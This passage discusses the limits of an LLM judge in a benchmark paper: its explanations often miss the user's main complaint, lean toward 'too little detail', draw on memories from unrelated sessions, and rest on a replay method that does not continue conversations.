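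The benchmark paper describes three patterns found by reading the judge's explanations, but it does not report how often the judge's reasons matched the users'. Some reasons matched, as when user and judge both complained that a travel plan lacked details. More often, the judge named a real weakness that was not the user's main complaint. It also chose "too little detail" too readily. In one case, the user said the reply had not met their requirement, but the judge complained about missing prices and itinerary details. A developer who acted on the judge's complaint would make the reply longer without fixing what the user disliked.

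In the third pattern, the judge's memory of other conversations interfered with its explanations. One user asked for help with an anniversary gift and was unhappy with the reply. The judge correctly chose the label "unmet requirement", but explained it with preferences about travel and language learning from the user's other sessions. A check of the labels alone would have missed this useless explanation.

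The benchmark also includes a limited form of replay. It replaces the original reply with another model's and has the judge predict the user's rating, but it doesn't continue the conversation from there. This can show that a better answer about parking would have pleased the user at turn 4 of the failed booking, but not that the user would still have arrived to find no room.
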